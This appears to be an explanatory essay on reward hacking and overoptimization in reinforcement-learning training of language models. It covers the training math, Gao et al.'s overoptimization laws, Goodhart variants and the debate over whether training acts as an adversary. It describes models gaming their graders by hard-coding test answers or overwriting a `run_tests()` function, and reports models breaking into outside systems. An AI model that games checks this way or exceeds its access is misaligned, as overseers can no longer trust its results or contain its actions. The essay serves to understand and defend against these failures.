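# Does training act like an adversary? The evidence from reward hacking and overoptimization

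## Training on an imperfect score, and two ways it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use this method in the later stages of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then shapes how they use that ability to answer questions and carry out tasks.

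Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, or for a program that does what the customer needed, so developers train models on something they can measure and accept that this score will sometimes be wrong. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In language models, this happens in two different ways, one slow and one abrupt.

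### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. It can be a single paragraph or a long session in which the model reads files, edits code and runs commands.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the loop to a short cycle: sample several answers to each question, shift the model toward the ones that scored well, and repeat. In one common version, the policy produces $K$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for a prompt $x$, the grader returns rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ change in proportion to

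$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - b_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make rollout $y_k$ more probable. The bracket sets the size and sign of the move, and $b_k$ is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem and only the first passes. The bracket is 1 − 0 = 1 for the first attempt, which becomes more likely, and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for each of the others, which become less likely.

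The formula uses only the value of the reward, regardless of how a rollout earned it. It also compares only rollouts that the policy produced. If all four attempts fail, or all four pass, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This matters in practice to people who build training tasks. Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 of them in 2026 in the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI. Several said that a task should yield at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

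### Two kinds of grader

For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, developers usually train the grader too. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, to output a single number $r$ for any prompt and answer, so that the numbers predict the choices:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

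A 1-point lead for the first answer corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a person prefers it, and a 3-point lead to a 95 percent chance. The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Once trained, the reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything the people compared.

For code and mathematics, a program can do the grading. Lambert's example is a request for a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The grader checks that `fib(0)` returns 0, `fib(1)` returns 1 and `fib(10)` returns 55. The reward is 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed. Engineers call these "verifiable rewards". The term can mislead, because the grader verifies only three outputs, and a function could pass all three checks but return wrong answers for other inputs.

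### Proxy reward and true reward

Training raises the average of a score, the *proxy reward* $R$, over the policy's rollouts. The designers care about the average of the *true reward* $R^*$, which measures what they want, but they cannot train on it directly because nobody can compute it for each rollout. In experiments, researchers replace $R^*$ with a measure they trust more than $R$, such as a larger reward model or a hidden set of extra tests, and often call it the *gold reward*.

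The Fibonacci grader shows how the two can part. This function earns full marks:

```
def fib(n):
    return {0: 0, 1: 1, 10: 55}[n]
```

This function stores the three answers and crashes on every other input. Its proxy reward is 1, but its true reward is close to the minimum. The grader is flawed because it uses three fixed, guessable inputs. Such a flaw is a *loophole*, and a behavior that uses it is an *exploit*. For tasks where the model must repair existing software, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit more strictly, as a change that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference repair.

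*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. The stored-answer function is a clear example. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks for coding agents, defines the term in similar words. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses it more broadly, for any policy whose trained reward rises while the true objective falls, which also includes overoptimization.

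That name is *overoptimization*, the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the word in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for what happens when a policy trains too long against a fixed reward model. For example, a chatbot's answers may first become clearer, then become padded and flattering while their scores keep rising. Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, but the padded answers score well on new prompts too. As Lambert points out, the measure is at fault, so new prompts don't correct the problem.

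### Measuring how hard training has pushed

To talk about "too long" or "too far", researchers need a measure of how much the policy has changed. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the trained policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_0$ from which training started:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

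To calculate the divergence, we draw outputs from the trained policy, work out how many times more probable each one is now than it was at the start, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a chatbot used to open 10 percent of its answers with "Certainly!" and now opens half of them that way, with nothing else changed, the divergence is about 0.51 nats. If a policy used to produce some type of answer once in a thousand attempts and now produces only that type, the divergence is at least 6.9 nats.

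Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point and away from text on which the reward model is unreliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent work that omits this penalty. Lambert explains that many developers of reasoning models dropped it, partly because they regarded test-based rewards as less prone to overoptimization. Such rewards may be less prone to gradual decline, but a policy could still exploit a loophole in the tests.

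KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, which is only a rough guide to harm. A policy can drift far in style without affecting either reward. As Gao and colleagues note, a very small but well-targeted change can also alter behavior substantially while using little of the KL budget.

There is a way to push on a proxy without training the policy at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The distribution of answers that users see shifts even though the model's parameters stay fixed, and the standard formula for the shift is short:

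$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 16$ this gives 1.8 nats, and with $n = 1{,}000$ about 5.9. If one in a thousand of a model's answers contains some oddity to which the grader gives the highest possible score, and no other answer reaches that score, best-of-16 will return an odd answer about 1.6 percent of the time. With the same model, best-of-1,000 will return one about 63 percent of the time.

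### A slow decline and a sudden switch

The first pattern occurs mainly with reward models. For example, a user might ask a chatbot why their bread is dense. Early in training, the chatbot replies with one curt line about yeast. Later, it lists the likely causes in order and explains how to check each, so both the quality of the answer and its reward-model score have risen. But the people whose choices trained the reward model tended to prefer answers that looked thorough and sounded sure, and further training pushes the chatbot toward such answers. The score keeps rising, but the quality does not, as the reply grows to eight paragraphs, compliments the user on the question, and states a possible cause as certain.

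As KL divergence increases, the proxy reward keeps rising. The true reward stays below it, rising for a while, then leveling off and falling. The gap between them widens gradually, with no single point where something goes wrong. An engineer who tracks only the proxy reward would think the run was going well, because that number never stops rising.

The second pattern is best known from code. A model is learning to solve programming problems, and its prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, `run_tests()`. Through an oversight, the grader loads that function first and then runs the model's code in the same program, so a solution that defines its own `run_tests()` replaces the real one. For a long time, the model writes honest solutions and earns more reward because they get better.

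Then one rollout happens to include a function with that name that checks nothing, and the rollout passes. If the problem was hard and every honest attempt at it failed, only this rollout has a positive bracket in the update, and the policy shifts toward it. The next batches contain a few more like it. Because the trick works on every problem, including those the model cannot solve, it gets more reward on average than honest attempts, and soon nearly every rollout overwrites the tests. Over the course of training, the share of rollouts that cheat stays near zero, rises steeply, and then levels off near 100%. The point at which the exploit becomes common, often set at half of all rollouts, is its *onset*. The proxy reward jumps at the same time, which can look like progress.

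The type of grader does not fully determine which pattern appears. A reward model can have a sharp flaw, and weak tests can let code get gradually sloppier. As an example of a sharp flaw, Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which models build text) because an accident of the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores.

### Why the difference matters to an engineer

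Does either pattern show that training searches out flaws as an attacker would, or does training make errors whose size an engineer can estimate in advance? Training has no intentions, so "adversary" needs careful definition here, but the practical contrast is familiar from computer security. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in ten million sessions is a minor nuisance, but its rarity no longer protects anyone once someone goes looking for it.

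An engineer who builds training tasks faces this choice daily, because each loophole takes work to close. In *Multi-step SWE*, for example, the grader runs the agent's code under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs, and it shuts down the agent's processes before computing the score. For tasks that reward speed, it generates fresh inputs at grading time so that a function cannot return answers it stored during an earlier check. A step whose tests fail to run scores zero, since a model could otherwise pass by preventing them from running. The builders Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder described "many many iterations" of checking for it. A task typically costs 200 to 2,000 dollars to make. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer then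 spends about 2,400 dollars on computing to train on it, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to make.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* proposes that, before spending that money, the people who assemble a training set need to know what fraction of its tasks reward an incorrect solution. How useful this number is depends on the answer to the question above. If harm grows in proportion to how often ordinary rollouts run into flaws, the engineer can fix the common flaws, estimate the damage from the rest, and start the run. If training behaves like an attacker, a set in which 1 percent of tasks are exploitable may end up little better than one with 10 percent, and a rare flaw that nobody thought worth fixing may ruin the run.

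Closing every loophole is hard, and perhaps impossible. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, except in trivial cases, any proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward allows some policy to gain on the proxy while losing on the true reward. The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but an engineer needs to know whether a given training run, starting from a given model, will ever reach one, which the theorem does not address.

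Large companies are making these decisions now. Fortune (2026) reported that after incidents in which their models broke into outside computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both named their training environments as one cause. Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month that April and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. Deciding how much effort to spend on a loophole that no model has yet exploited in a rollout is harder than deciding what to do about flaws found in such a review.

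## What it would mean for training to act like an adversary

An engineer can treat a loophole that no rollout has yet used as a rare fault or as a weakness that training may find and exploit. Engineers who take the second view often compare training to an attacker, but they mean quite different things by the comparison.

### Three meanings of "adversary"

Training can't intend harm, because its update rule multiplies rewards by gradients and nothing in it can have intentions. Nobody defends the comparison to an adversary in that literal sense.

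A more modest claim is that training selects for high scores, and so reaches flaws in the scoring that chance would seldom reach. Selection can do this without a mind behind it. The online essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for a low number of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might expect, but others took longer to develop, and in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Cannibalism met Wade's criterion because it also lowers the number of adults.

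Reinforcement learning can find weaknesses in the same way, even in very strong systems. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that the program won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation that went into training KataGo. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had shown little sign of such a weakness.

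The strongest claim is that training produces an opponent, even if nobody meant it to: a model that works against its designers, for instance by looking for ways around its grader and hiding what it finds. Evidence that training selects for exploits does not establish this. The insects in Wade's experiment knew nothing about it, and a policy might overwrite its tests only because it happened to do so in a few attempts and was rewarded.

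### Security mindset

Much of the argument goes back to *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization he co-founded. One of the speakers, a computer security professional, describes a system that reads one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs, of which $10^{100}$ make the system misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not turn up one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the system might find one. When the other speaker concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be clever, the professional replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." When something is selecting for odd states, they no longer turn up only by accident.

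Yudkowsky borrows the term *security mindset* from the security expert Bruce Schneier and divides it into two parts. The easier part, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is defending against mistakes in your own assumptions. For example, a paranoid programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key, but this still assumes that nobody will get the key. A programmer with security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a guess but can't feasibly be reversed, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

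For a coding task, someone using ordinary paranoia would list ways to overwrite `run_tests()` and add a check against each, whereas someone with a security mindset would build a grader that the model's code cannot touch. The separate account in *Multi-step SWE* is meant to achieve this.

Security professionals also fix failures that look harmless. Some companies used to send automatic emails from donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, as well as bounced emails containing bank statements. A loophole that no model has used looks harmless in the same way.

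The kilobyte example overstates the danger from reinforcement learning, though. The attacker in the story understands the system, whereas the update rule only compares rollouts that the policy has already produced. If a rollout had one chance in $10^{2300}$ of containing an exploit, training would never find it. But a language model was trained on a great deal of code, some of which replaces test functions, so an exploit that would be extremely improbable as a random string of characters may turn up once in 10,000 attempts. Training can then make the exploit more common by reinforcing the rollouts that contain it.

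Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, uses a simple model to show how selection can make a rare outcome likely. A draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 less than once in ten thousand times, but the largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed 4. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization, adversarial or not, distorts small probabilities in this way.

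His other example concerns a slightly wrong target. If ten numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 is usually near 0 or 1, with about equal chances of each. Changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference. But with a million numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. An error of 0.002 in the target therefore reverses the outcome, and a trial with ten numbers would not have revealed the problem.

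### Whether a search needs an enemy

Skeptics reply that training has no attacker in it. A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, does not adapt to defeat anyone. If a technique yields a well-behaved model 99 times in 100, using it does not make it less reliable the next time. Machine learning also tolerates crude changes that would ruin a cryptographic system. An engineer can double the size of a model and change nothing else, and training usually still works. Users do look for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, but the chatbot does not steer ordinary conversations toward such prompts. The skeptics therefore see little reason to adopt habits from security, where engineers do face attackers.

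Defenders of security mindset can grant nearly all of this. They describe training as a neutral search for a program that does well on a given objective and given data. Such a search will return a program that overwrites its tests instead of an honest one if the cheating program scores higher. The adversarial care is therefore needed when people choose what to optimize. The skeptics' own advice, not to reward a model for bad actions, supports the same conclusion, because an imperfect grader will sometimes reward bad actions and nobody has a full list of the cases where it will. The two sides still disagree about how many of the objectives people might choose lead to trouble.

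FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar point about reward models. It allows that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly stupid optimization process, and adds that when a helper model supplies the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of the objective. The paper therefore rates the incentive to exploit as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and as low for imitation learning, where the model only tries to match human demonstrations. By this account, the same algorithm, such as gradient descent, can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on the setup.

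People also disagree about whether engineers can learn from their mistakes as they go. The computer scientist Yann LeCun once said that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way to add terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behavior appeared. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a forum post from late 2019, argues that anyone who patches one flaw and then relaxes is assuming that no powerful search will look for similar ones. In a government computer system, for example, an intruder may already be inside by the time someone notices the flaw.

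Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended a more hopeful position in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. Shah agreed that a powerful adversary would call for security, but thought the better plan was to avoid building one. He expected that future systems would need common-sense rules to work at all, so they would not ruthlessly pursue one simple goal. A system that is uncertain about its goal also has reason to avoid extreme states, because an extreme state tends to be good for only a few goals. He also hoped that unforeseen behavior would first appear in failures short of catastrophe, so people could start to plan for it. All of this assumed that AI would improve gradually.

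Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky, too, wants to avoid building adversaries, but would not base a safety plan on the assumption that this is easy. Shah answered that a plan without that assumption would take much more time and effort, and that it was an empirical question whether there was enough of either.

Events since then support one of Shah's expectations better than the other. Warnings did come before any catastrophe, including an incident in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. But understanding the rules did not keep the models from breaking them. Even a language model asked to judge the break-in would have called it wrong, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) observes, but nobody had used that knowledge in scoring the models.

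### Learning as the source of pressure

For readers who find talk of "weird forces" unconvincing, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* attributes the pressure to learning. It starts from the premise that no amount of force can make a true security assumption false, so an assumption that fails must have been false all along. The designers of a training run assume, roughly, that the model can learn the behavior they want and will not learn the behavior they don't want. RSA encryption relies on the same type of assumption, that nobody with the public key and the encrypted message has enough computing power to work out the private key.

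Suppose the assumption about training is false, and some unwanted behavior is learnable. A weak learner may never discover it, but a stronger one is more likely to, because it is better at finding out what works. The designers would therefore prefer a weaker learner. The essay treats this preference as the mark of an adversarial situation, whether or not anything in the system has hostile aims. For example, someone might train a model to be a very capable programmer by rewarding performance and penalizing every security hole the reviewers detect. The first time the model writes a hole that they miss, it receives full reward, and training strengthens the habit of writing holes that reviewers miss.

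A commenter objected that false assumptions do harm whether or not the system can discover them. A nuclear reactor or an aircraft control system built on a bad assumption can fail without understanding anything. The commenter added that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or even tell someone. The author replied that the assumptions at issue are about the learning system and what it will learn, such as the assumption that a model trained to predict human text will learn to think as humans do.

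That reply narrows the thesis. It no longer covers every false belief an engineer may hold, but it does cover reward hacking, because "the behavior that scores highest will be the behavior we intended" is an assumption about what the policy will learn. The reactor falls outside the thesis, since a reactor with a design fault does not become more dangerous by getting better at learning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It grants that the policy is in some sense adversarial to its reward model, but adds that the policy is only maximizing reward, as its designers trained it to do. The essay compares the intended behavior to a ball resting in a shallow dip with a deeper hole nearby. Patching the grader raises the walls around the dip, but every increase in optimization power makes them easier to get over. AI research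 has usually gained from methods that use more computation, but here more computation works against the designers. The essay concedes that this argument concerns the long run, and that better grading could still achieve a great deal before any such limit is reached.

### When the model does the searching

A model that plans may run a search of its own. *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* discusses whether such a search would exploit flaws in the model's own judgment of which outcomes are good. The person who posed the question suspected that imagining a system that attacks its own safeguards already assumes the system was badly built. One answer was that an agent that considers many plans and picks the one its internal *value function* rates highest will tend to pick plans that the function overrates. The agent's search then exploits errors in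 its own judgment, even though nobody told it to.

Another participant disagreed, with an example about diamonds. Suppose training has produced an agent that values diamonds, and whose concept of a diamond is right in ordinary cases but would also accept certain clever fakes. The agent could look for the fakes, but it has no obvious reason to. Its training rewarded thoughts about geology and about methods that had produced diamonds before, but never the thought "find a loophole in my idea of a diamond". People also have blind spots, and few of them search for plans that would exploit these.

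The first participant answered with a simple model of training in which the agent stumbles on a flaw in its value function about every 100 steps, and human feedback takes about 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, training strengthens whatever part of the agent suggested trying something odd. The correction repairs the value function but does not penalize the habit of trying odd things, so the habit may survive until the next flaw. The reply was that habits that lead to real diamonds receive steady reward in the meantime and should displace the odd one.

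Both sides describe what training reinforces, and their answers depend on how often odd attempts earn reward. An ordinary agent with a fairly good grader may rarely earn reward this way. On a programming problem that the model cannot solve honestly, an odd attempt may be the only kind that earns reward, and the argument from diamonds is then unconvincing.

### Two quantities

Both framings can be stated exactly. Write the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward as $R - R^*$. The average-case framing measures the expected gap under the starting policy $\pi_0$, over prompts $x$ from the training set:

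$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_0}\left[R(x,y) - R^*(x,y)\right]$$

The adversarial framing measures the largest gap that any possible output could produce:

$$W = \max_{x,\,y}\left[R(x,y) - R^*(x,y)\right]$$

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers a special case in which the grader returns 0 or 1 and never rejects a correct response. A hack is any incorrect response that the grader accepts. The gap is 1 for a hack and 0 for everything else, so $A$ is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that are hacks. If one rollout in 10,000 is a hack, $A$ is 0.0001. $W$ is 1, and it would still be 1 if the share were one in a trillion, so an engineer can lower $W$ only by closing every loophole.

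$A$ and $W$ don't predict the result of training by themselves. $A$ describes the model before training, and a hack's probability changes as the policy does. $W$ is an upper bound on the trained policy's average gap, which may never come close to it. (Both are limiting cases of a single formula, depending on how hard the selection is.) To make predictions, the average-case framing also needs a rule for how harm grows during training, most naturally smooth growth from $A$. The adversarial framing needs the claim that training gets close to $W$ in practice.

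There is one kind of grading error for which the average-case view works well. Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and fails right answers at a rate $\rho^-$, regardless of anything else about the answer. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference, which is what training learns from, is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If both error rates are 20 percent, $J$ is 0.6, and training pushes toward right answers with 60 percent of its normal strength. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Tolerance varies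 between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30 percent, although $J$ was still positive.

Errors that depend on a feature of the answer, such as a keyword, behave differently, because a policy can learn to produce the feature. Gupta and Joshi call a wrongful pass *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They report that exploitable errors can halt or destroy learning, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. The structure of an error therefore matters more than its rate, so $A$ alone is not a good enough measure. $W$ alone is not enough either, because whether an error is exploitable still depends on how often the policy can produce its trigger.

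### Five tests

The framings disagree about things that experiments can measure.

| Test | Average-case framing | Adversarial framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does harm depend on how likely the flaw was at the start? | Yes, roughly in proportion | No, a rare flaw can do full damage |
| 2. Can engineers extrapolate losses? | Yes, from a curve fitted early on | No, early data may show nothing |
| 3. When engineers close a flaw, does the model move to another? | No, harm falls by that flaw's share | Yes, while any usable flaw remains |
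| 4. Do stronger models or optimizers exploit more? | No, they make fewer mistakes | Yes, they find more |
| 5. Does the model reason about its grader? | Seldom, since exploits are accidents | Yes, if the model works against its designers |

How likely the starting policy is to hit a flaw may matter in a way that neither framing predicts. In a run of one million rollouts, a flaw that the starting policy hits once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 100 times without any help from training, and one that it hits once in 100,000 attempts would turn up about 10 times. If training amplifies whatever turns up, both flaws may end up in nearly every rollout, and the tenfold difference will have affected only how soon that happens. A flaw with a one-in-a-trillion chance would almost certainly never appear. Harm would then depend on whether a flaw's starting likelihood is above some threshold, and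 not on how far above or below it is.

Extrapolation can predict a failure only if the failure has already begun to appear in the data. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does so from the first update, and an engineer can watch the error grow. But if no rollout has yet overwritten the tests, the measured loss from overwriting is zero, and extrapolating from those measurements predicts that it will stay zero.

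Closing a flaw helps much more in the average-case framing than in the adversarial one. Imagine three loopholes that the starting policy uses in 1 percent, 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent of its rollouts. In the average-case framing, closing the most common one cuts the share of harmful rollouts from 1.6 to 0.6 percent. In the adversarial framing, it does little more than delay the problem, because the other two loopholes also earn full reward and training will settle on one of them.

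We can apply the learning argument by comparing strong models with weak ones to see whether designers with a flawed grader would be better off with a weaker learner. The comparison is fair only if the tasks and the grader stay the same. Even then, greater capability has opposing effects. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it also solves more problems honestly, so there are fewer problems on which it can score well only by cheating.

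Reasoning about the grader is mainly relevant to the claim that the model itself works against its designers. A model that writes in its reasoning that the tests check only three inputs, and then hard-codes those three answers, is doing more than repeating an exploit it found by chance. The absence of such reasoning would prove less, because training can reinforce an exploit in a model that never mentions the grader, and because a model can leave its reasons unwritten. Mentioning the grader is also not always a sign of opposition, since a careful programmer also asks what the tests will check.

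## Smooth divergence in reward-model experiments

Most of the evidence for the average-case framing comes from learned reward models. When a policy optimizes against one, the true reward usually diverges from the proxy reward so gradually that researchers can fit a formula to the divergence. In one case, they chose the formula before collecting the data that tested it.

### A reward model in place of people

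The formulas come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to know how hard a policy can safely optimize against a reward model. Human judges would have been very expensive, because they would have had to rate answers at every stage of training, and small differences in quality take many ratings to detect. The researchers used a large reward model instead. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train language models to follow instructions.

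The researchers built 100,000 comparisons from pairs of answers written by the policy, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which neither method used. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured gains in standard deviations.

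### Two laws and their peaks

KL divergence behaves roughly like the square of a distance, so the researchers worked with its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

$$R^*(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R^*(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

In both laws, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast those gains diminish. Both values depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

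The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak lies at $d = a/2b$, where the score is $a^2/4b$. The score falls back to its starting value of zero at $d = a/b$, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. It reaches zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the peak lies at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, and the score returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out.

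With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Best-of-16 achieves a gain of 0.99, so sampling about ninety times as many answers adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain also falls slowly after the peak. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 answers and reaches zero at roughly 200 billion. For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148.

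Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, about 10 nats, and the formula still fit. This is the study's best evidence that engineers can extrapolate losses, since nobody could have tuned the formula to data that did not exist yet. The test for reinforcement learning was easier to pass. The researchers fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the shape of the curve.

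The coefficients $a$ and $b$ also changed smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $a$ fit every proxy, and only $b$ fell as the proxies grew. An engineer could therefore measure a few small reward models and estimate the peak gold score for a larger one. The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and above that more data helped.

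These formulas are empirical fits. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start of training, but a version with a finite slope there extrapolated worse. No formula fitted the proxy scores well. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so values in nats are not directly comparable between the two methods. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, and its effect was much like that of stopping the run early.

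The divergence is also smooth only when averaged over many questions. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. On a single question, the gold score jumps up or down when a new answer becomes the best by proxy score. These jumps come at different points for different questions, so they don't show up in the average.

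### Why the true reward turns down

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimizing a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal. Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their curves.

The mildest is the *regressional* effect. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise $Z$ that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Anyone who selects for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score $r$ is

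$$\mathbb{E}[R^* \mid R = r] = r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(R^*) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise and the quality have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has one of 2. The shortfall doubles, but the expected true reward still rises. The fraction is always positive because variances are positive, so selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward. This kind of noise can therefore explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy, but not why it would fall.

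The result does not depend on exact normality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true reward, very large errors are rare enough, and the true reward has no ceiling, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Heavy-tailed error, where huge values are more common, can leave a policy no better than it started. They add that independence seems to fail in practice. This failure could explain the decline, but the error would have to be larger for the kinds of answers that optimization favors.

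In an *extremal* effect, the proxy is accurate for ordinary answers, but optimization moves the policy toward unusual ones. Suppose $s$ is an answer's length above some minimum, its true quality is $s - 0.1s^2$, and the reward model was trained only on answers with $s$ between 0 and 1. In that range the second term never exceeds 0.1, so the reward model may well learn that quality equals $s$. A policy trained on that proxy will write longer and longer answers. Their true quality peaks at $s = 5$ and falls back to zero at $s = 10$, while the proxy score keeps rising.

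This toy formula has the same form as the best-of-n law, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. Because the error is present from the start, precise early measurements could be used to predict where the peak will be. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to account for most of $b$, and also gave answer length as an example. On this reading, $b$ decreases as the reward model gets larger because larger models are more robust when the policy moves away from familiar answers.

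Selecting on an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so selecting on the proxy does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

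The *adversarial* effect needs a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this effect because their models, from the GPT-3 series, were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be, warned that their laws might then break down, and advised caution in extrapolating from the laws. They also suggested that adversarial effects might arrive with sudden changes that break the trends.

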